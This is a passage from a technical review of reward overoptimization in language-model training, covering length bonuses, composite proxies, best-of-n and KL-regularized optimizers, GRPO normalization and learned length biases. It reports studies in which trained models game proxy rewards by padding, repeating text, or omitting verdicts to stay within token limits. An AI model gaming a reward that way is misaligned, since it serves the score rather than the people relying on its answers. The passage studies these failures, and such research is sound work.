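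A length reward can fail quickly if it always rises with length, but it can stay useful over a similar period if it stops rising past some length. This doesn't refute Kim and Seo's explanation. Training on Singhal and colleagues' reward for 5,000 steps and scoring the outputs with StarlingRM-34B would test that explanation directly.

### Features that kept the gold reward rising

Kim and Seo's larger aim was to build a reward from simple features that the gold reward would follow all the way. They multiplied the length reward by two further features and then changed the formula for some questions:

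- The repetition penalty is the fraction of an answer's three-word sequences that are distinct.
- Query relevance measures how similar the answer is to the question, according to a text-retrieval model called Contriever.
- For the final version, GPT-4 sorted questions into open-ended and closed-ended ones. Closed-ended questions, such as how many films a series has, earned no length reward. Their answers scored by similarity to a reference answer, multiplied by the repetition penalty.

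The first two columns below give the rank correlation between proxy and gold reward across checkpoints. A correlation of 1 means the two always rise together. The last three columns describe answers from the models trained on Anthropic's data.

| Reward | Anthropic data | AlpacaFarm | Tokens | Repetition | Relevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 | 351 | 0.32 | 76.5% |
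| Length × repetition penalty | 0.05 | 0.63 | 285 | 0.17 | 81.6% |
| Length × repetition penalty × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 | 305 | 0.13 | 84.8% |
| With separate rule for closed-ended questions | 0.99 | 0.97 | 243 | 0.09 | 85.1% |

The repetition penalty made the late decline much smaller but didn't remove it. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the same problem and remedy. A model with a length-shaped reward padded its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself, and a penalty on repeated sequences shortened the reasoning and improved the results. Query relevance then prevented the sharp drop in Kim and Seo's gold reward, although relevance alone didn't raise the gold reward at all. The separate rule for closed-ended questions produced a slower start and the steadiest rise.

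That last gain has two possible sources. The rule stops rewarding length where length is useless, and it also uses reference answers, which carry information about quality that no surface feature has. Kim and Seo tested the sorting by assigning question types at random. This lowered the win rate on AlpacaFarm from 37.2% to 34.8%, and the score on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with short, constrained answers, from 34.9 to 28.4. The sorting therefore matters, but the test doesn't show how much the reference answers contributed.

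The SuperNI results also raise some doubt about the gold reward. A policy trained directly on StarlingRM-34B scored 17.3, about half the starting model's 34.9, while training on Kim and Seo's final reward left the score unchanged. A rising gold curve in these experiments therefore means better answers to open-ended requests, but perhaps worse answers on other tasks.

### Adding features or multiplying them

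Kim and Seo multiplied their features so that each would limit the effect of the others. Suppose relevance runs from 0 to 1, and an on-topic answer has 200 words and a relevance of 0.9, while a rambling one has 500 words and a relevance of 0.1. Their length rewards are 2 and 5, so length alone favors the rambling answer.

| Answer | Length reward | Relevance | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
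| On-topic | 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Rambling | 5 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.5 |

Under the sum, 80 extra words offset the 0.8 difference in relevance, so the rambling answer scores higher once it passes 280 words. Under the product, it has to be more than nine times as long as the on-topic answer, or over 1,800 words. Kim and Seo's training limit of 512 or 768 tokens rules out answers that long. Without a limit, a long enough rambling answer would score higher under the product too, unless its relevance were exactly zero.

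Part of the product's advantage comes from how the sum is weighted. If relevance counted ten times as much in the sum, the on-topic answer would score 11 and the rambling one 6, and the rambling one would need over 1,000 words to match it. The product also does little to discourage on-topic padding, since another hundred words at a relevance of 0.9 still add 0.9 to the reward. This may be why query relevance didn't make the answers any shorter.

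The evidence in Kim and Seo's appendix is weaker than their argument. On AlpacaFarm, the product won 37.2% of comparisons and the sum 36.2%, a difference well within sampling error for 805 prompts. The sum's answers were longer (199 tokens against 165) and somewhat more repetitive, and it scored 31.4 on SuperNI against the product's 34.9. Kim and Seo give no gold curve for the sum, so we don't know whether its gold score would have started to fall.

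The better reasons to multiply are theoretical. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compare a response that has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties with one that has chances of 45% and 99%. Reward models usually score in log odds, and adding the log odds gives both responses the same total. But if the judgments are independent, the chance of being good on both properties is the product of the two chances, which is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second.

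*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows that in GRPO, adding a length term to the task reward gives length differences a fixed weight in the advantage, even when every answer in the group has the same task reward. Multiplying the two instead makes the effect of an answer's length scale with its task reward, so an answer with zero task reward gains nothing by changing length. Li, Lou and colleagues used this to make answers shorter, but the algebra is the same for a length bonus.

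Comparisons of multiplying and adding rewards have given mixed results for features other than length. In *SAIL-RL* (2025), multiplying three rewards beat averaging them by 3.3 points on a visual mathematics benchmark, because averaging let the model make up for poor reasoning with a correct final answer. In *Self-Harmony* (2025), a product and a sum led to about the same accuracy when the sum's weights matched each factor's influence in the product. A single bad factor in a product can wipe out the whole reward, so *SCOPE-RL* (2026) keeps every penalty factor above zero.

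### Answers that run out of room

A limit on response length stops an otherwise uncapped reward from growing forever, but it can also cut off long answers before they finish. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) rewarded mathematics solutions with 1 for a correct answer or −1 for an incorrect one, plus the response's length as a fraction of the maximum. Although a correct response always outscores an incorrect one under this formula, accuracy fell because responses grew longer and fewer finished within the limit. When Xin and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRPO, the limit cut off 52.9% of responses by step 54.

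This probably happens because, when every response in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and a response that reaches the length limit gets the full length bonus. Training on hard questions therefore makes the policy more likely to write up to the limit, and this can also happen on questions it would otherwise have solved.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, removed correctness from the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The proxy was a weighted sum of citations (1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and length (0.3), each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average and capped at three. They prompted the model to give its verdict on the last line and limited responses to 256 tokens.

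On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Almost all of the drop came from missing answers, since the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Average length rose from 107 words to 193, and in the second half of training responses averaged 250 tokens, just under the limit. The proxy kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, which was more than the token limit allowed.

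Length had the smallest weight in this proxy. One standard deviation of length was about 67 words, so the 86 extra words added roughly 0.4 to the score, less than a fifth of the proxy's total rise of 2.2. (Length dominates another score in the study, the "Confidence Theater Score", but Sahoo and Shenk recorded that score without training on it.) Citations and jargon also add words, so responses might have reached the length limit even with no length term. Training again with the length weight set to zero would show whether they do.

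The study's "true reward" fell only slightly as the model became useless, because it doesn't penalize missing verdicts. It gives +1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, 50% of responses had a correct verdict and 40% a wrong one, for an average of 0.10. Afterward, 7.2% had a correct verdict and 3.7% a wrong one, for an average of 0.035. If a missing verdict had counted as −1, the average would have dropped from 0 to −0.86.

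Sahoo and Shenk interpret the result as strategic abstention and prove that never answering is optimal under their proxy. The proof assumes that a response can have the same surface features with or without a verdict. The proxy then scores both the same, so the proof gives no reason to prefer abstaining to an equally long response with a verdict. The token limit does give a reason, because a verdict at the end uses tokens that could hold more rewarded text. Training on a learned reward can also push responses to the token limit. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), a reward model whose scores closely followed length drove answers to the maximum of 1,024 tokens by step 60.

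The legal experiment is a less clear example of the extremal effect than Kim and Seo's. Accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, with no early rise. Even before training, the length-dominated score was slightly lower for correct answers, so some of the harm may come from a relation that already held among ordinary responses. The cutoff itself is a change in regime in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because a response can grow to 256 tokens and keep its verdict but loses it beyond that, however good the reasoning. Sahoo and Shenk ran a single seed. They note that testing the trained model with a larger limit would show whether the cutoff caused the collapse, in which case the verdicts would reappear, or the policy had learned to leave them out.

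## Errors confined to some responses, under different optimizers

In the legal experiment, the token limit harmed only the responses that reached it. A length bonus distorts the ranking even among ordinary answers, because making any response longer increases its bonus. An experimenter can instead add an error to the scores of only some responses and leave the proxy equal to the gold score for the rest. The error does no harm until optimization reaches the affected responses, and some optimizers reach them much sooner than others.

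### Reversing the top of the scale

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, planted an error among the best responses. They generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with a small Pythia model and used the scores of a summarization reward model as gold. Their proxy was

$$U = \begin{cases} a - bV & \text{if } V \text{ is in the top } c, \\ V & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

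with a and b positive. Within the top group, a better summary therefore gets a lower proxy score. They ran the test with c at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%.

Under best-of-n, the gold reward first rose with n and eventually fell. If both rewards are expressed as percentiles among the reference responses, the proxy percentile u of the selected response has density nuⁿ⁻¹. With the top 5% reversed, the calculated average gold percentile peaks at 96.3 when n is about 50 and then falls toward 95. With the top 20% reversed, it peaks at 85.5 when n = 12 and falls toward 80. Neither average falls further, because even the response with the highest proxy score is at the bottom edge of the top group by gold reward. Overoptimization in this test therefore still selects very good responses.

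Khalaf and colleagues also tried soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λU). At λ = 0 the choice doesn't depend on the proxy, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With the best λ for each n, soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from n ≈ 50 onward, even when only the top 5% was reversed. They measured this gain by how often the chosen summary's gold reward exceeded a random summary's by at least 10%, not in percentiles. They needed gold scores to find the best λ, so a developer who has only the proxy can't repeat the procedure.

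A second example of theirs has a worse error at the top. The proxy is a percentile x, and the gold reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled so that its maximum is 1. It peaks at x = 12/13 and drops to zero at the highest proxy score. Under best-of-n, the expected gold reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \frac{n}{C\,(n+12)(n+13)}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{13}\left(\frac{12}{13}\right)^{12}.$$

This gives 0.19 for a single draw, 0.68 at n = 12, 0.32 at n = 80 and 0.03 at n = 1,000. Soft best-of-n with λ near 13 stays at about 0.67 no matter how many responses it draws, because λ limits how strongly it favors the top of the scale.

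### When the gold reward turns only once

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that would make overoptimization predictable. According to the theorem, as n grows, the expected gold reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The four possible patterns are steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise (which they call "reward grokking"), and immediate decline. The theorem assumes that the gold reward is bounded and that more optimization shifts probability toward higher proxy scores in a regular way. Best-of-n meets the second condition, but they don't guarantee that soft best-of-n does.

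These assumptions are too weak. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for responses between the 20th and 60th proxy percentiles and again between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. Under best-of-n, its expected value is

$$0.6^n - 0.2^n + 0.999^n - 0.99^n.$$

It falls from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.09 at n = 8, climbs to 0.70 at n = 255, and then falls toward zero. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Both of their examples satisfy this condition, but a proxy with errors in several regions may not. Their tuning method looks for a single turning point, so with such a proxy it could settle on the wrong one.

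They also offer a test that distinguishes the regimes by whether the gold reward is rising or falling at each end of the proxy scale. The slope at the top determines what happens at very large n, but the slope at the bottom doesn't determine whether the gold reward first rises or falls as n increases. If the top 90% of scores are reversed, the gold reward rises at the bottom of the scale and falls at the top, so the test predicts a rise followed by a fall. But the average gold percentile falls immediately, from 50 at n = 1 to 42 at n = 2.

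### Errors among high and low scores

The location of an error matters just as much for the KL-regularized optimum. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, consider proxies that keep the same set of scores but assign them to the wrong responses. Express both rewards as percentiles, and let g(u) be the gold percentile of a response at proxy percentile u. With s = 1/β, the optimized policy then beats a random reference response with probability

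$$\frac{s}{e^{s}-1}\int_0^1 g(u)\, e^{su}\, du.$$

The KL divergence depends only on β, because rearranging the scores doesn't change their distribution. The table applies the formula to their patterns of error and, in the last column, to another pattern.

| KL (nats) | Correct proxy | Worst 10% reversed | Worst 90% reversed | Best 10% reversed | Worst 1% ranked on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
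| 0.65 | 80.7% | 80.7% | 49.3% | 80.3% | 76.8% |
| 2.0 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 84.2% | 92.3% | 77.9% |
| 2.9 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% | 59.7% |
| 5.9 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 90.1% | 0.9% |

Reversing the worst tenth has no visible effect. Reversing the worst nine tenths does a lot of harm at first, but by 2.9 nats the policy has nearly caught up, because it now draws mostly from the tenth that the proxy ranks correctly. Reversing the best tenth has little effect at 0.65 nats, but with further optimization the win rate levels off near 90%.

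Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a reward can guide training if it ranks high-quality responses correctly. The proxy in the last column is a counterexample. It ranks the worst 1% of responses as the best and orders the rest correctly, so it ranks excellent responses correctly relative to each other, yet its win rate falls below 1%. The proxy needs to rank accurately among the responses it scores highly, whatever their quality. The patterns Zhang, Wang and colleagues used don't show the difference between high-quality and high-scoring responses, because they move scores only within the top group or within the bottom group.

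The formula also requires the proxy score to depend only on gold reward, so two responses with the same gold reward must get the same proxy score. A length bonus breaks this assumption when one response is longer than the other.

Their training experiments support the weaker claim that accuracy on strong responses matters more. They wrote grading rubrics by comparing pairs of responses from either a good model or a stronger one. Rubrics based on the good model's responses agreed with the gold judge slightly more often on weak responses (67.9% against 66.7%) and less often on strong ones (42.2% against 45.8%). The accuracies on strong responses are below 50% partly because ties counted as errors. Policies trained on rubrics based on the stronger model's responses did better on all four sets of prompts, by 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points. The two kinds of rubric probably differed in other ways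 too, so this evidence is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of where the errors lay.

### One proxy, three optimizers

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) holds the proxy fixed and changes the optimizer, using a model with five possible outputs, which is small enough to solve exactly.

| Output | Starting probability | Gold reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
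| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates outputs d and e, which are rare. Proxy B overrates output a, which is the worst output and already the most common. The expected gold reward starts at 0.31.

Full reweighting is the KL-regularized optimum, with 1/β up to 20. Selection is best-of-n, with n up to 4,096. The third optimizer stands in for a prompt edit, which can shift a model's behavior only in certain directions. It multiplies the probabilities of a to e by exp(tf), where f is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, and it can set t to any value between −2 and 2.

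| Optimizer | Proxy A, highest gold | Proxy A, final gold | Proxy B, final gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reweighting | 0.666 | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Best-of-n | 0.680 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Prompt-like family | 0.607 | 0.603 | 0.042 |

Under proxy A, much of the large apparent difference in safety between the three optimizers comes from where each one stops. Full reweighting would also end at 0.100 if 1/β kept growing. The prompt-like family does well only because t is limited. At t = 5, its gold reward would be 0.29, slightly below its starting value.

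Selection and reweighting also use the proxy scores differently. Best-of-n uses only their order, so it returns e whenever e is among the samples. Reweighting also uses the size of the gaps between scores. Output e scores only 0.08 more than d and starts out seven times less likely, so reweighting makes e more likely than d only when 1/β exceeds ln 7/0.08, or about 24. If e scored 0.921 instead of 1.00, best-of-n would behave the same, but reweighting would need a 1/β of about 1,900. The two methods come much closer when proxy scores are spread evenly. Khalaf and colleagues show that, for uniform scores, drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution (plus one) comes within 0.007 nats of the KL-regularized optimum for the same proxy reward.

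Under proxy B, the gold reward falls from the first step with every optimizer. This failure is easy to detect in advance, because proxy B's correlation with the gold reward is −0.43 under the starting distribution. Proxy A's correlation is 0.93, and its large errors are on outputs that make up only 4% of a typical sample, like the rare padded answers in the earlier three-answer model.

A KL limit protects much better against errors on rare outputs than against errors on common ones. Putting all the probability on e requires a divergence of ln 200, or 5.3 nats, while putting it all on a requires only ln 2, or 0.69. The prompt-like family reaches a gold reward of 0.042 under proxy B with a divergence of just 0.44 nats. Wahi points out more generally that moving further from the starting policy doesn't necessarily expose an optimizer to larger errors, since a short move may lead to a common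 output that the proxy overrates.

Wahi does give one guarantee based on distance. If the proxy's error varies by at most M between outputs, the average gap between proxy and gold reward can change by at most

$$M\sqrt{\frac{D_{KL}}{2}}.$$

For the prompt-like family under proxy B, the bound allows an increase of 0.44, and the actual increase is 0.39. In a composite proxy, M is αR, the bonus weight times the range of the feature. With a yes-or-no feature and α = 0.5, a policy within 0.5 nats of the reference can increase the gap by at most 0.25. The bound does not determine how the gold reward itself changes.

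### Errors that training doesn't reach

Reweighting and best-of-n describe where optimization can end up. A model trained by gradient steps also has to get there, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze which responses gain probability on the way. They study policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, for a simple policy with one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty. Each output y has a logit, a number that determines its probability relative to the others. If the outputs share no features, the logit changes at the rate

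$$\pi(y)\,\big(U(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[U]\big).$$

The difference between an output's reward and the average reward is multiplied by the output's current probability. An output that the policy almost never gives is therefore barely reinforced, however high its reward.

Suppose a policy has only two outputs, and the rarer one has a reward one point higher. The rare output's probability, p, grows at the rate 2p²(1 − p)². The table shows how much optimization each method needs before the rare output makes up half of the responses. Training time here is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

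| Starting probability | KL-regularized optimum (1/β) | Best-of-n (n) | Policy gradient (training time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 69 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 693 | 506 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 693,147 | 500,000 |

Making the output ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the required 1/β, but training takes about ten times as long. The KL-regularized formula will favor any possible response if 1/β is large enough, but it doesn't show how long training would take to find that response.

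Shang and colleagues prove a more general result for errors on improbable outputs. If two rewards differ only on such outputs, training on either for a fixed time gives nearly the same policy. The guarantee weakens very quickly as that time grows, so it does not show that rare errors stay harmless in a long run. For example, if the rewards differ by one point and feature vectors have length one, keeping the policies within 0.01 of each other in total variation distance up to time 1 requires the affected outputs to have an initial probability below about one in a million. Up to time 2, that probability must be below about one in 24 billion.

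This helps explain why training never found two of the planted features in CHERRL. Suppose a feature initially appears in one of every 10,000 responses and earns a bonus of 0.5 without affecting quality. In the KL-regularized optimum, responses with the feature become the majority once β falls below 0.054. In a GRPO run that draws 100,000 responses, the feature would appear about ten times. Normalization gives each appearance more weight, as the earlier GRPO calculation showed, but it can't reinforce a feature that no response in the group contains. The rule that training time is inversely proportional to starting probability also matches what Lyu and colleagues measured for flaws in their judges.

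A flat gap between proxy and gold reward is therefore weak evidence that a bonus is harmless, because the policy may not yet have found the responses that earn it. However, the calculation probably overstates the delay in real models. When outputs share features, a rare output also becomes more likely if it resembles a common one that scores well, and a neural network can apply what it learned on one prompt to another.

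### Errors that speed up learning

The same dependence on probability means that some errors can help. Suppose the best output has a gold reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 92%, and bad ones have a reward of −1 and a combined probability of 7%. The average reward is 0.676. Each output gets a push equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.01 × 0.324 = 0.003 for the best output and 0.92 × 0.124 = 0.114 for the mediocre one, about 35 times as much, so the policy moves toward the mediocre output. Once almost every response is the same, the rewards hardly differ and training nearly stops.

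Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. The average drops to −0.98, and only the best output gets a positive push, so the policy moves directly toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best output starts rare enough. Their conditions are narrow, since the policy must begin with more than 88% of its probability on the mediocre output. Their simulations with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 showed the same stall and escape.

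No error can help in this way at the KL-regularized optimum, because reweighting by the gold reward already gives the highest expected gold reward any policy can reach for a given KL divergence. An error is useful only because gradient training falls short of that optimum.

The mechanism can also harm the developer's results. If the proxy gives a bad but common output a middling score, the policy may stall at that output even though a better one has a higher proxy reward. A deliberately added bonus could therefore lower a finished run's gold reward without changing which output the proxy ranks first. An experimenter who compares the run with a control after the same number of steps would see a lower gold reward, but longer training might close the gap.

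Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO to satisfy two constraints. One reward gave half a point for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When the model started out much more likely to satisfy one constraint than the other, partial credit sometimes taught it only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When it started out about equally likely to satisfy either, both rewards usually worked. In some cases in the appendix, partial credit taught both constraints and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the starting probabilities alone don't determine the result.

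They also adjusted the usual accuracy score for reward models to ignore mistakes that are harmless according to their theory. The adjusted score usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with the improvement in gold reward stayed below 0.4, so their categories leave most of the difference between good and bad reward models unexplained.

### What normalization does to nominal weights

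Unlike the optimizers discussed so far, GRPO and its variants rescale rewards before using them, so training may not apply the weights written in the proxy's formula. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, for models trained on correctness and response length together. Correctness can be treated as the gold reward, and the length term as the known bias added to it.

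Suppose a model gives four responses to a problem. One is correct and has a length reward of 0.98. The other three are wrong and slightly shorter, each with a length reward of 1.00. With equal weights, the totals are 1.98, 1, 1 and 1, and standard GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of 1.73. *GDPO* standardizes each reward separately, so the correct response gets +1.73 for correctness and −1.73 for length, which sum to zero. The 0.02 difference in length reward cancels a one-point difference in correctness because dividing each reward by its own standard deviation makes the two differences the same size.

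Standard GRPO avoids this cancellation, but when all four responses in a group are right or all four are wrong, the weight on length drops out, as in the earlier GRPO calculation. If the model solves 30% of its attempts, this happens in about a quarter of groups.

Wang, Chen and colleagues still standardize each reward separately but multiply its weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is how close the reward's average is to its maximum. A larger γ takes more weight away from rewards that the model has nearly maximized. In the example, if the group is typical of the batch and γ = 0.75, the correct response's advantage rises from zero to 1.36.

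DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on mathematics problems with several values of γ. The length reward was 1 up to 1,024 tokens and fell to zero at 2,048. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Training | Correctness | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| γ = 0 (same as *GDPO*) | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 |
| γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 |
| γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 |

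At γ = 0, the model kept shortening its responses until almost all earned the full length reward. On four separate benchmarks, its average accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.6%, and its average response length fell from 2,212 tokens to 487. At γ = 0.75, average accuracy was 49.9% and average length was 856 tokens. By the end of that training run, the standardized correctness reward counted nearly four times as much as the length reward, relative to their nominal weights. The model trained with ordinary GRPO had the lowest accuracy, 33.2%, but its reward also included a formatting term and a KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalization.

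Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the length reward set to zero on randomly chosen responses. Without this error, training raised correctness by 9.9 to 11.7 percentage points. Adding the error to 10% of responses changed final correctness by less than half a point. Adding it to 30% lowered final correctness by 5.9 points with *GDPO*, 2.1 points with γ = 0.75, and 10.2 points, nearly the whole gain, with a method that sets weights according to how much each reward varies. Random zeros make the length reward vary more without adding information about the response, which can lead such a method to rely on it more. These are single runs, but they fit the earlier result that errors unrelated to quality can erase a gain without turning it into a loss.

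## How learned biases differ from an added term

A composite proxy has a known error because somebody wrote it down. A reward model trained on human judgments gets its errors from data, and nobody has a formula for them. Describing such a model as V + αB can't be wrong, but only because the form fits everything. For any proxy U and any gold reward V,

$$U = V + (U - V),$$

so calling the difference a bias and setting α to 1 turns every proxy into a composite one. The form is informative only if the difference is simple (a feature that somebody can name and count), stable (the same on new prompts and after training has changed the responses) and separate from quality (as large for good responses as for bad ones).

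Suppose the proxy U and the gold reward V are independent normal variables with variance one, so the proxy contains no information about quality. The error U − V is then negatively correlated with V. A response with V = 2 has an average error of −2, which cancels its quality. In the notation of the earlier bell-curve model, α is √2 and ρ is −1/√2, so 1 + αρ is zero and optimizing the proxy doesn't change the gold reward. This proxy can still be written as "gold reward plus a bias", but that is a strange description of a score unrelated to the gold reward.

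The difference between a proxy's score U and the gold score V also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If U = 2V, the proxy ranks every response correctly, yet its "error" U − V equals V. Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural scale. For this reason, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) leaves the reward axis of its plots unlabeled. Subtracting one model's scores from another's measures a bias only when both are on a common scale.

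### Is the gold reward inside the proxy?

Critics of modeling a proxy as V + X, true value plus an error, object that this assumes the proxy contains true value everywhere. A badly specified proxy might not contain true value at all. It would then match true value on the training data only because of what that data happened to contain, and be unrelated to it elsewhere.

One participant in the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argues that Goodhart's law concerns generalization, not approximation. A reward that is slightly off everywhere does limited damage, as in the earlier αR bound, and the danger comes from regions where it is wildly wrong. The other participant replies that at 20 they tried to maximize the pages they read per day, and shifted to lighter, faster books. Those books were ordinary and had always been available, so the metric failed without having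 to generalize to anything strange.

Critics object to the assumption that a proxy is the gold score plus a bias, but for a composite proxy this is true by construction. If two responses have the same length, a length bonus cancels and U ranks them exactly as V does, however far the policy has drifted. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this test. A language model wrote correct and incorrect solutions of similar length to grade-school mathematics problems, averaging 171 and 184 words. An older reward model based on DeBERTa scored the correct solution higher only 49.5% of the time. When the language model expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words, the figure rose to 83.7%. On these problems, the reward model responds to length and hardly at all to correctness, so the critics are right about it. Four newer reward models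 scored the correct solution higher 75% to 85% of the time at similar lengths, so a gold score plus a bias is a more plausible description of them.

An added term can be useful without resembling a real reward model, because the experimenter can isolate its effect by repeating the run with α at zero. There is also some reason to expect a learned model's error to be a sum of terms. A model trained to approximate V may leave out some components of V and pick up others that V lacks, such as ways to fool a rater, and each of these appears as a term in U − V. Experimenters would still have to measure whether the terms are simple, stable and separate.

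### The shape of a length bias

Most corrections for length bias assume that reward changes linearly with length. Zhao and colleagues instead estimated the relationship from data. They trained reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data, then trained a small network to predict each response's reward from its length alone. Reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly.

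The difference is large for a policy that can write long responses. If a bonus grows by one point over the first 100 tokens and then stops, a line fitted to the short responses predicts five points at 500 tokens, where the real bonus is still one. The line keeps rewarding extra tokens after the real bonus has stopped growing, so an uncapped linear bonus would exaggerate the padding that this reward model encourages. Not every reward model flattens out so early, though, since the one in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* drove responses to a limit of 1,024 tokens.

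The fitted curve shows the shape of the relation but gives no value for α, because the network's training objective is its correlation with the reward, which stays the same if its predictions double. The curve also mixes bias with quality. If 100-token responses in the data are better than 20-token ones, part of the early rise reflects their quality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often favor detailed responses and sometimes ask for them.

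They then trained the reward model to be uncorrelated with the fitted curve and compared it with two linear corrections: a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per token, and ODIN, which trains separate scores for length and quality. In the Gemma2-9B results below, the first two columns give accuracy on human comparisons, and the last two give best-of-8 win rates against the starting model, with and without a statistical adjustment for length.

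| Correction | People preferred the longer response | People preferred the shorter response | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 47.6% | 65.8% | 62.9% |
| Length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 65.6% | 62.7% |
| ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| Fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.8% | 66.7% |

Without a correction, the reward model did worse than chance when people preferred the shorter response. With the fitted curve, its accuracy was nearly the same whether people preferred the shorter or the longer response. The fitted-curve method's length-controlled win rate was 3.2 points above ODIN's here but only 1.2 points above it with Qwen2.5-7B, and the smaller gap is within sampling error for a benchmark of 805 prompts. The methods also differ in more than the shape of the curve, so the comparison is weak evidence that the shape explains the difference.

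A learned length bias may change sign from one set of prompts to another. In the mathematics test, AllenAI-Llama-8B, a newer reward model, scored the correct solution above the incorrect one 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute such penalties to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length. Yet on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of varied prompts, the same model tended to give longer responses higher rewards (rank correlation 0.37). Some of that correlation may reflect quality, but no single positive α could describe both results.

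Correlations pooled across many prompts can also overstate the bias among responses to the same prompt. For the five reward models, the pooled rank correlations between length and reward on RewardBench 2 ranged from 0.27 to 0.61. Among responses to the same prompt, on a different benchmark, the mean absolute correlation was only 0.10. Best-of-n and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so an experimenter who sets α to reproduce a pooled correlation may add far too large a bias.

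### Bonuses that depend on quality

Even a bias with a simple shape may apply differently to good and bad responses. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, divide a response's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy, and spurious ones, such as formatting. In their theoretical model each attribute is either present or absent. The true reward is a quadratic function of the causal attributes alone. The learned reward may also include spurious attributes and products of causal and spurious ones. With one attribute of each kind, C and S, it could be

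$$U = C + bS + cCS.$$

A composite proxy is the special case with c = 0. The product term can matter more than its size suggests. Let C be 1 for a correct response and S be 1 for a confident tone, and suppose half of the responses are correct. The first proxy below has b = 0.6 and c = 0. The second has b = 1.2 and c = −1.2, so a confident tone raises the scores of incorrect responses only.

| Response | Gold reward | Added bonus | Bonus for incorrect responses only |
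|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect, confident | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Correct, plain | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, confident | 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

An experimenter who rewrote a sample of responses in a confident tone would measure an average bonus of 0.6 under both proxies. However, strong optimization of the first proxy leads to correct, confident responses, while strong optimization of the second leads to incorrect ones. The resulting loss of one point exceeds the 0.6 that the αR bound would allow if a confident tone always added its average bonus. Errors also depended on quality in the earlier noisy-band example, but there quality affected their spread rather than their average.

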